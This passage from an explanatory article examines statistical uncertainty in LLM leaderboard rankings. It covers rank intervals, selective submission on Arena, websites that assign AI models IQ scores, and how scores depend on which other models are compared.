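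Arena's rule is too cautious for a single pair of models, as it is with IQ scores. If two models were equally good and had equally wide bands, their bands would be separate by chance only about once in 180 times, instead of once in 20. But each model's rank depends on 426 such comparisons. If all 427 models were equally good, a typical model's band would still be separate from those of two or three others. The problem is smaller in practice because most models are far apart and only close rivals can cause this error, but the rank spread has no guaranteed 95% coverage.

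The standard solution works with differences between models from the start. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build the interval in three steps:

1. Test every pair of models for a difference in each direction, using paired results.
2. Correct for the number of tests, for example with Holm's method.
3. Count the models that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse.

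A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its rank is between third and fifth.

How strict the correction should be depends on the claim. A marginal interval has a 95% chance of containing one particular model's rank, which is enough for judging whether that model is in the top ten. Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of all being right, which a reader needs to rely on the whole table. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gets simultaneous intervals by estimating the likely size of the largest error among all the pairwise differences. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*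 (2026), a comparison of two models named in advance can use its own interval, but declaring an overall winner requires a correction for the whole set of comparisons. The 15-point gap between Arena's first and third models would pass the ordinary test with a p-value of about 0.01, but it would fail a corrected one if a reader had found it by searching ten pairs for a significant difference.

Resampling the data and recording how often each model lands in each place doesn't give reliable rank intervals when models are tied. If five models are equally good, each could hold any of the five places, so a valid interval should include all five. In simulations with ties in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), resampled intervals included all the tied places only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the three-step method.

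Rank intervals also get wider for narrower kinds of prompt, because fewer votes are relevant. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found that the order of five older models changed with prompt length, and that for long prompts the data could not separate several of them. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) reduces the problem by assuming that a model's strengths in different task categories are related. On 81,150 Arena votes in ten categories, this gave much narrower rank intervals than analysing each category separately.

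### How many published orderings survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested all 394 gaps between adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found statistical support for three. By contrast, in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, 34 of the 36 pairwise comparisons between nine models were significant after correction, and both exceptions were between neighbours.

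In a third case, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), from the Bundesdruckerei in Berlin, tested 39 models on German-language tasks for public administration. The table counts only neighbouring pairs and includes Kotawala's results for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Leaderboard | Models | Neighbours told apart | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 395 | 3 of 394 | Significant gap, uncorrected |
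| MÖVE, summarising | 39 | 7 of 38 | Separate bands |
| MÖVE, answering questions | 39 | 2 of 38 | Separate bands |
| MÖVE, extracting topics | 39 | 1 of 38 | Separate bands |
| MMLU-Pro, top ten | 10 | 5 of 9 | Paired test, 80% power |
| APEX-Accounting | 9 | 6 of 8 | Paired test, corrected |

The criteria differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. MÖVE's overlap rule misses some real differences. Kotawala's criterion is also stricter than ordinary significance, because it asks whether the benchmark is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. (When Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related, the MMLU-Pro figure fell to three of nine.)

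Most of the variation probably comes from crowding. When 395 models are ranked by score, neighbours will be nearly equal however good the benchmark is. Moving up one place on the Open LLM Leaderboard was therefore almost never evidence of a better model. The ranking could still be useful for comparing models a hundred places apart, which could differ clearly.

### Scores, ranks or tiers

Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading most of their results as tiers. Mistral-Large-3 was clearly ahead of the other 38 models at summarising. For answering questions, the top model's error band overlapped with those of 15 others, so the top tier had 16 models. The top tier had seven models for extracting topics and ten for the combined score. A government office can then choose within the top tier on other grounds, such as energy use or how much the developer discloses.

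Grouping models into tiers is close to how many psychologists treat IQ, and it has the same advantage of not depending on how the scores are spaced. Tiers also stop readers from treating a half-point lead as meaningful.

Overlapping error bands don't always sort models into clear tiers. On Arena, the first model's band overlaps with the third's, and the third's overlaps with the fifth's, but the first and fifth don't overlap, so no grouping can put every overlapping pair together and keep the first and fifth apart. MÖVE avoids this problem by defining its tier only in relation to the top model. The tier's size still depends on how the benchmark combines its datasets. MÖVE gives each dataset equal weight so that small ones written specifically for German administration count. Weighting datasets by size would shrink the top tier for question answering from 16 models to four.

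The main objection to publishing only ranks is that they hide the size of the gaps between models. In Arena's detailed table, second and third place are 11 points apart, as are 24th and 42nd. First place and 120th are 99 points apart, so people would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer 36% of the time. A buyer who could save 90% of the cost by choosing a lower-ranked model needs to know how small the gap is.

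An error band on the rank doesn't fix this, because with enough data even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on MMLU with 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate result, each model got a single, certain rank, although the models in the middle had nearly the same accuracy. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranks became uncertain, and three different models could have been fourth from the top. They suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as two percentage points.

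Publishing only ranks would discard more information for Arena than for an IQ test, because a ten-point gap on Arena corresponds to a predicted share of votes that anyone can check against new votes, while ten IQ points have no agreed meaning in terms of ability. Ranks also depend on which other models are listed. Meta's best model was third with 1511 points before Gemini 4 Neon joined, and fourth with 1512 afterwards. Arena currently publishes the score, its error band and the rank spread together, which is better than publishing any one of them alone, though the rule for the spread could be improved.

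### Biases that no interval shows

More votes make an error band narrower but do not correct a bias in the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported in May that votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons, had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena estimated both effects and removed them from the ratings, which it could do because it knew every model's position and developer.

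Selective submission is harder to correct. Arena allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the version they chose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. (Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

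Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a 95% band of ±10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 10 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, the band around it will miss the true rating about half the time, even though the band for each copy was calculated correctly.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores' error bands overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

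The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena replied that the critics had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Models with 3,000 to 4,000 votes now have error bands of about ±10 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would gain 11 or 12 points by luck alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants is plausible only if voters really like some variants more than others.

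In that case much of the gain is real, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But a company with 27 attempts still has an advantage over a company with one, and the variant that Arena's voters prefer may not be better at anything else. LMArena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit, for example three variants at a time, and wanted every score published permanently.

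LMArena's strongest argument is that the part of a score due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and 27,000 from afterwards, an initial excess of 11 points shrinks to about one. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. But if the old votes still count, the model in this example would keep more than half of its excess when the label was removed.

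A fixed set of questions has no such remedy, since nobody adds results after publication. Readers can't correct the score either, because they don't know how many variants the developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead would lose its statistical support. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies give a developer fewer chances to get lucky. In their examples, 27 related variants needed the same correction as five to 19 independent ones. Three leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard had statistical support, but the one for third place would lose it if the developer had tested as few as three variants.

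## AI systems placed on the human IQ scale

Arena's ratings compare models only with other models, so a score of 1,527 doesn't show how a model compares with people. At least two websites give AI models an IQ instead. One, Tracking AI, put OpenAI's o3 at 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Another, AI IQ, uses a completely different method and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 136 in May 2026, VentureBeat reported.

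For a person, an IQ of 136 is a statement about other people. It lies 2.4 standard deviations above the norm group's mean, so only about one person in 120 of the same age would do as well on the same items under the same conditions. (CryptoSlate's headline says o3 surpassed 98% of people, but 136 is above 99.2%. The top 2% is the cutoff for joining Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.)

A person's IQ score also supports predictions about tasks the person has not tried. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern g. A psychologist can therefore guess something about a person's vocabulary and arithmetic from pattern puzzles alone. A model's IQ score needs separate evidence for the comparison with people and for these wider predictions.

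### Tracking AI and the Mensa Norway test

Tracking AI gives models the free online test from Mensa's Norwegian branch. It has 35 puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes completes the pattern. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* page says scores run from 85 to 145 with a population average of 100, but it doesn't describe a norm group or an error band. The branch also offers a supervised test, and its *IQ testing* page calls the online version unauthorised but "a good indication" of IQ. Mensa International provides its copy "for entertainment purposes only".

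Early models failed the test, partly because they misread the pictures. For *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Tracking AI's founder, Maxim Lott, therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a smart blind person to draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which gives an IQ of 85, the lowest score on the scale. Some models did worse. Lott noticed that each question was worth three IQ points in that range and extended the scale downwards at the same rate. Someone who guesses at random gets 35/6, or about 5.83, questions right:

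85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) ≈ 63.5

A program that only picks letters at random gets an "IQ" of 63.5. A person who guessed would get the same score, but a psychologist would not accept it as a measure of that person's ability.

Tracking AI later added a private test of 100 pattern puzzles. These are some of the scores that news outlets have reported:

| Reported | Model | Mensa Norway | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
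| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro, puzzles in words | 122 | 107 |
| April 2025 | o1 Pro, puzzles as pictures | 86 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| July 2025 | o3 | 133 | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 136 |

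The 2025 scores were averages over a model's seven latest attempts, and CryptoSlate noted that Tracking AI published them without standard deviations or confidence intervals. If each question is worth three points throughout the scale, an IQ of 136 means 30 right answers out of 35. The Wilson interval for that result is 71% to 94%, which gives a rough IQ band of 120 to 144. That is twice as wide as the band for a human IQ test with a reliability of 0.96. Repeating the same 35 puzzles seven times hardly narrows the model's band. Electronics360's *How smart are AI models?* (2025) reported that o3 dropped to 133, a difference of one question.

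CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150, although the human test stops at 145. Lott's rule of three points per question would give 151 for a perfect score, so Tracking AI may have also extended the scale upwards. A few weeks later, VentureBeat reported 145 for the same model, the same as xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode. Either way, the test no longer had enough hard questions to separate the best models. CryptoSlate nonetheless used the 150 to claim that GPT-5.4 Pro's IQ was higher than 99.96% of people's, which a test with a maximum of 145 can't establish.

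### AI IQ's twelve benchmarks

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, built AI IQ without using an IQ test at all. It takes a model's results on 12 existing benchmarks and sorts them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified, SciCode |
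| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

For each benchmark, a curve that Shea calibrated by hand converts the model's result into an implied IQ. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions:

IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_mathematical + IQ_programmatic + IQ_academic)

In mid-May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (132), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 131) and Claude Opus 4.6 (129). Several Chinese models scored between 112 and 118. GPT-4-turbo, which the site's chart places in October 2023, scored about 75.

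Shea lowered the ceilings on easy benchmarks and those whose questions may have leaked into training data, to keep them from inflating scores above 100. Harder benchmarks have higher ceilings. A model needs results in at least two dimensions to get an IQ, and any missing results lower its score. This penalty stops developers from gaining by publishing only their best results, but a model may also look weak just because nobody has tested it on, say, ProofBench. A wider error band would reflect the missing results without lowering the estimate.

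Errors in the hand-drawn curves affect the comparison with people more than the ranking of models. A curve that gives scores ten points too high raises all similar models by about the same amount and mostly preserves their order, but the claim that GPT-5.5 is at the level of a person with an IQ of 136 depends directly on the curves being accurate. VentureBeat reports that the site shows the shape of each curve but has not published the raw data or exact formulas as open datasets, so outsiders can't easily check the calibration.

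AI IQ also publishes an "EQ" score for emotional intelligence, half of which comes from a benchmark judged by Anthropic's Claude. To offset possible favouritism, the site subtracts 200 Elo points from every Anthropic model's result on that benchmark. Benchmarking sites rarely correct for such a bias. But on the usual Elo scale, a 200-point lead raises a model's expected win rate from 50% to 76%, so an error in the size of the adjustment could easily reorder the EQ table.

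According to VentureBeat, the charts show "roughly 60 points of improvement in 30 months". The distance between 75 and 135 comes from the curves, and steeper curves at the bottom would have produced a larger gain from the same benchmark results. The charts therefore don't establish a speed of two points a month. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ordinal benchmark data can't answer questions about how fast AI is progressing.

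The bottom of the scale also corresponds poorly to human ability. About one person in 20 has an IQ of 75 or less, and many of them find ordinary schoolwork very hard, whereas GPT-4-turbo could write a competent essay in several languages.

### Whether people took the same test

People do take Mensa Norway's test, but they see pictures and have 25 minutes, while most of the top models on Tracking AI have read descriptions in words, with no comparable time limit. On the public test, switching between words and pictures changed o1 Pro's score by 36 points, or about 12 questions. By July 2026, this gap had closed for at least one family of models. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) that GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test with or without pictures.

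The link between scores on the private test and human scores is less certain. Tracking AI uses a scale on which the human average is 100, but in April 2025 CryptoSlate criticised the lack of information about how the site converts correct answers into IQs.

AI IQ uses hand-calibrated curves instead of the norm group used for a human test. Shea could test the curves by giving the 12 benchmarks to a representative sample of adults and checking whether their average is 100, which it probably wouldn't be. Most adults would solve few or none of the FrontierMath problems but do much better on the abstract puzzles.

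### Questions the models may have seen

The Mensa Norway puzzles have been online for years, so the answers may be in the models' training data. In April 2025, every model in the table that was given the puzzles in words scored lower on the private test, by between 9 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 31 points (GPT-4o). The private test may also be harder, so the gaps don't cleanly measure contamination. A fixed difference in difficulty would lower every score by about the same amount, and the gaps vary, but with error bands this wide, chance could explain much of that variation.

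Contamination does not explain the progress since then. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test, the same as o3 had scored on the public one 15 months earlier. CryptoSlate notes, however, that using private questions can't rule out indirect exposure, such as developers training their models on very similar puzzles.

### Whether the items measure the same ability

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), the computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo pointed out that relatively simple programs could already pass some IQ tests. Passing showed little about what else a program could do, whereas a person's result on the same test helps predict how they will do on many other tasks. They still thought the approach behind IQ tests was better than judging AI by chess or quiz shows, but they wanted tests for machines to have a mathematical definition of what they measure.

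*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Tom Sühr and colleagues, 2025) argues that because psychologists calibrate human tests to human populations, giving one to an AI model without checking that it still works risks misdescribing what the score measures. It also calls for tests designed for AI.

The psychologist Russell Warne goes further in *What is the IQ of artificial intelligence?* (2025), arguing that giving a machine an IQ score "has no scientific basis" because IQ depends on human cognitive processes. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells IQ tests for people. His claim seems too strong. If a model's results on the puzzles predicted its results on other tasks as well as people's results do, the score would be useful however the model produced its answers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's "yet" and the other 2025 paper's demand for validation both allow for such evidence.

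The evidence for placing AI systems on the human IQ scale is mixed so far, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is a striking case against it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. AI IQ gave the leading models of that spring IQs of about 130. A person with that IQ would be very unlikely to fail nearly every puzzle that ordinary people can solve, so readers could not have inferred the models' weakness from their scores. Models have improved quickly since then, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup in November.

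### Averaging an uneven profile

Suppose one model scores 130 in all four of AI IQ's dimensions and another scores 170, 150, 110 and 90. Both get an IQ of 130. That number doesn't show which dimension the second model scored 90 in, which matters a great deal to a buyer who needs a programming assistant.

People have uneven profiles too, and psychologists still give them an overall IQ. It works tolerably because a person's abilities are related. How far the same holds for models is something an analyst can check, but the analysis needs results from many models. (Some scales use the models themselves as a norm group, which raises further problems.)

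AI IQ's formula also has a mathematical flaw that would remain even if all four curves were perfect. The average of four IQ scores is not itself an IQ score, because its standard deviation is smaller than 15. Suppose that, in people, each pair of the four dimensions had a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the average would then be

15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4) ≈ 11.9

Few people are exceptional in all four areas at once, so a person who averaged 136 would be 36/11.9, or about three, standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of about 145. Publishers of human tests account for this by norming the overall score separately. AI IQ's formula does not, so its top models look less exceptional than they would on a human test. Shea can't calculate the right correction without results from people on all four dimensions.

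### Studies with human results

Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes an early attempt, in which a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a Wechsler test for adults. ChatGPT's verbal IQ was 155, measured against a norm group of 2,450 people. On Vocabulary, the scoring manual gives two points for a detailed definition and one for a loose example, which suits a program trained on huge amounts of text. ChatGPT couldn't take the nonverbal parts. A person with a verbal IQ of 155 would probably have a high nonverbal score too, but ChatGPT's verbal score doesn't support that inference.

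Three methods have given OpenAI's models of that generation IQs of 155 (verbal Wechsler), 85 (Mensa Norway in words) and 75 (AI IQ). The models were not exactly the same, and the one that scored 75 was among the stronger ones. By comparison, the pupil Asher's scores on three human IQ tests were at most 21 points apart.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compares models with people on a detective board game. Players receive the evidence in stages and answer open-ended questions. An automatic grader, checked against human assessors, marks the answers. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to roughly the top 5%. About half of the gain was steady improvement from one release to the next, and the rest was a jump that came with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

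The study also checked whether the same features of a case made it hard for both people and models, and mostly they did. The models did worse on longer cases, and reasoning models had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence. Sühr and colleagues ask for this kind of validation, and the results were fairly good, though they cover only one game.

The top 5% corresponds to an IQ of about 125 if the human group resembles the general population. But the percentile also has an error band, which depends on how many people took the test. Suppose 40 people take the test and two of them beat the model. The Wilson interval for the share of people who would beat it runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, which corresponds to an IQ between 115 and 133. With a norm group of 2,450, the same 5% would give 123 to 126. Only testing more people would narrow this part of the uncertainty, not adding questions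 or running the model more times.

A third approach combines human results from many benchmarks. In September 2026 a research group extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools the benchmark scores of AI models, by adding nine tiers of people as test-takers, from the average human to committees of experts. A single scale turned out to be a poor fit. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can be right for both. The group used four scales instead:

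| Scale | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine tiers |
| Agentic tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above the average human, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

These placements are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained scores, about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different scales. The group therefore required, for example, that an expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and assumed that each new model in a family was probably better than the last.

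Four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. The best models were above the average human at abstract puzzles in the six runs, but below in the four. On agentic tasks, the four runs had the models about to overtake every human tier. Both versions fit the data equally well, so an error band from the majority alone would leave out the disagreement about whether the best models had passed the average person at abstract puzzles. The result for scientific knowledge is much more trustworthy because it hardly changed between the two versions.

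### Why people want an IQ for AI anyway

Most readers have a rough idea of what an IQ of 130 means, but few could interpret a score of 40% on FrontierMath. VentureBeat quotes a technology commentator who found AI IQ's charts much easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table". The site argues that AI IQ, despite its faults, is better than comparing dozens of developers' tables, each with different tests.

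Some of this usefulness doesn't depend on comparing models with people. AI IQ plots each model's score against its cost, and in May 2026 the plot showed that models scoring 112 to 120 cost about $1 to $5 per task, while GPT-5.5 cost more than $30. Any index that puts models on one scale would allow the same cost comparison. Calling the score an IQ adds only a claim about how models compare with people, and that claim has the weakest support.

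People often want to compare a model with humans, for instance when deciding whether it could take over a job. *what ai scores while we can still keep score* (2026) gives the most careful version of this comparison. It estimates how rare a person who matches the AI system would be, then converts that rarity to an IQ using the normal curve. For mathematics, it uses competition results. About 7,000 of the 4.1 million Americans born in a given year qualify for the AIME, a selective school competition. That is about one in 600, which corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 144. A place on the six-person US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to 170, and a perfect score there corresponds to 177. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026 under the same official grading as the human contestants.

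This avoids several weaknesses of the two websites. People and machines attempt the same problems, which are new each year, and nobody has to draw a curve by hand.

The count is the weak point because most of the 4.1 million never enter a competition, and some of them could have done well with training. If ten times as many people had the ability to reach the US team, its Math IQ would fall only from 170 to 163. The change is small because, at this level, small differences in IQ correspond to enormous differences in rarity, which no IQ test has a large enough norm group to measure. A Math IQ of 177 also can't be used to predict performance outside mathematics. *There is no IQ for AI*, an essay by Gabriel Alfour that the post lists as a counterargument, argues that AI has no g factor.

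A developer can compare a model with people without using IQ scores by printing human results on the same benchmark next to the model's. On GPQA Diamond, for example, experts in the field score about 81%, skilled people from outside it score 22% (slightly below the 25% expected from guessing), and the best model in the September index scored 95%. Readers can see from these scores that the model beats experts at these science questions, but they can't infer anything about other tasks. It is hard to find enough people to test. For long agentic tasks, which matter most to an employer, the September index had only a handful of human measurements.

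## Scores that depend on which other models are compared

Testing people on AI benchmarks is slow and expensive, while results for hundreds of AI models are already public. Those models could be their own norm group, so that a score of 115 would mean one standard deviation above the average model rather than the average person. One well-known leaderboard first used a simple version of this idea and later dropped it.

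### HELM's mean win rate

Stanford University launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large collection of benchmarks, in November 2022. The original goal was to test "all the language models we had access to" on a representative range of tasks (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023, *HELM Lite*). HELM ranked the models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks.

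Suppose model X and model Y take two tasks, and each wins one of them. Y's developer then submits three slightly weaker versions of Y, which score 69% and 60.5%:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean win rate, X and Y only | Mean win rate, all five models | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 61% | 50% | 88% | 65.5% |

X still beats every other model on the first task, but it now loses to four models on the second. Y beats the three new models on both tasks. Y's mean win rate rises to 88%, although neither X nor Y has changed and X has the higher average score.

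HELM's newer leaderboards rank models by mean score, which adding other models can't change. The choice of measure can affect the ranking. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, published results for 11 models on five tasks with very long texts. GPT-4.1 mini came second by mean score and Llama 4 Maverick came fifth. Ranking the same results by mean win rate puts Maverick second at 72% and GPT-4.1 mini fifth at 65%. Three other models tie at 49%, but Amazon's Nova Premier would lead the other two if Stanford had not tested Amazon's two smaller models.

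Mean scores have a different weakness, which is that tasks with widely spread scores count for more. On one question-answering task in this set, the models ranged from 35% to 70%. On summarising novels, they ranged only from 11% to 18%, so the best summariser, Llama 4 Scout, gained almost nothing from its lead and finished eighth. (Each task had only 100 examples, so the one-point gap between second and fifth place is well within the error band anyway.)

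### The same model at 115 and at 91

A deviation score uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order, but it depends on the field just as much. If a model scores 70% on a benchmark where the average model scores 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, its deviation score is

100 + 15 × (70 − 60) / 10 = 115

Newer models then raise the field's mean to 75% and narrow its standard deviation to 8 points. The old model still gives the same answers, but its score is now

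100 + 15 × (70 − 75) / 8 ≈ 91

It has lost 24 points. At Flynn's rate of three points a decade, renorming would take about 80 years to lower a person's score by that much.

Both scores are correct descriptions of the model's place in a field. The difficulty is in saying which field should count, because a set of AI models lacks most of what makes a human norm group work:

| | Human norm group | Set of AI models |
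|---|---|---|
| Population | The residents of a country | No agreed list |
| Independence | Mostly unrelated people | Many models share a developer, a base model or training data |
| Rate of change | A few IQ points a decade | New leading models within months |
| Unit to count | One person | A version, an effort setting, or a model with its tools |

The models Stanford had access to were a convenience sample. Leaderboards also differ greatly in size. One on Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, had more than 2,000 entries in 2025, while a HELM leaderboard from the same period had 71. A model could easily be above average on one and below average on the other. Weighting each model by its number of users would come closer to a real population, but a few popular products would then make up most of the norm group.

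Deciding what counts as one model is also hard. For its Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, Stanford CRFM switched off "thinking", the mode in which a model reasons at length before answering, and excluded the whole class of models in which this was impossible. That made the comparison fairer for the remaining models. Another team might have listed each model once for every effort setting. Some companies also release far more models than others, so if every release counts equally, those companies largely determine the average. Singh and colleagues noticed that companies with more public models on Arena tended to have higher top scores.

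### Models that fail in the same way

Models are much less independent of one another than the members of a human norm group. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and checked how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
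|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Hugging Face, two models agreed about 7 points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair. The leading models, which people most want to compare, therefore seem to be the least independent.

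Some pairs of models are almost duplicates. On questions both got wrong, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such a pair should probably be counted as one member of a norm group, but nobody can do this reliably when developers don't disclose how they built their models.

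The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. A well-written exam question has a wrong answer that many people choose, and unrelated models may choose it too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models and each question, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers match, and counts only agreement above that rate as a link between the pair.

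Faulty questions can also make models look related. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 did. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, the most popular one would typically get about 23% of the choices. An error in the answer key is a good explanation when all 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer.

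Even so, related models clearly make a norm group less informative than its size suggests, just as related questions do for a benchmark. Suppose 200 models belong to 20 families of ten, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.7. The correction that Qiu used for grouped questions then makes the error band around the norm group's mean 2.7 times as wide, ±5.6 points instead of ±2.1. The 200 models are worth about 27 independent ones. (The 0.7 is only an illustration, since Kim and colleagues measured matching wrong answers and not the similarity of total scores.)

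Shared errors also make a model's score depend on which other model grades it. Kim and colleagues found that each AI judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

### A general factor that progress could produce

In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis observes that AI benchmark scores are positively correlated, much as human mental test scores are, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. This counts against Gabriel Alfour's claim that AI has no g factor.

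The samples are small by the standards of human testing, where a test publisher may try out hundreds of items on thousands of people. The ranking of the 11 models on Stanford CRFM's long-context leaderboard had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on a general leaderboard, but with so few models, the 95% band runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.97. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but a typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

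A general factor among models could also mean something different from g. Imagine two benchmarks that are completely unrelated within any one generation of models, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. The next generation is 20 points better on both. If an analyst pools equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the two benchmarks is

100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

where 100 is the variance between the generations and 25 the variance within each. The pooled data would show a strong general factor even though, among current models, doing well on one benchmark says nothing about the other. A buyer choosing between two new models could not rely on it.

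Real benchmarks are probably related within generations too, but the strength of the relationship depends on the mix of old and new models in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that two analyses of language models only a few months apart found different factors. It attributes this to the changing set of models, and notes that samples of people are stable enough to avoid the problem.

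### Release schedules and benchmark design

Lewis uses a thought experiment to show how a ranking can mislead people about the speed of progress. One company has a far better model than anyone else, and all its competitors have given up. If it releases the model in a single step, the top of the ranking rises by one place. If it first releases 100 small upgrades, the same model ends up 100 places higher by the same date, so progress looks much faster.

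Deviation scores also depend on how many models a company releases. In a field of 200 models with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, an older model that scores 70% has a deviation score of 115. If a company adds only its final model, which scores 90%, the older model's deviation score drops to 114.5. If the company instead adds 100 models averaging 85%, the score drops to 102.

Lewis also argues that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models. Benchmark selection rules support this. Stanford CRFM picked long-text tasks partly because recent models had not yet mastered them, and Zhou and colleagues accepted only benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%. These rules are sensible, since a test that every model passes can't rank them, but they mean that the spread of scores partly depends on the designers' choices. Replacing easy reading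 questions with hard programming questions would raise the rank of a model that is good at programming, even though the model itself had not changed.

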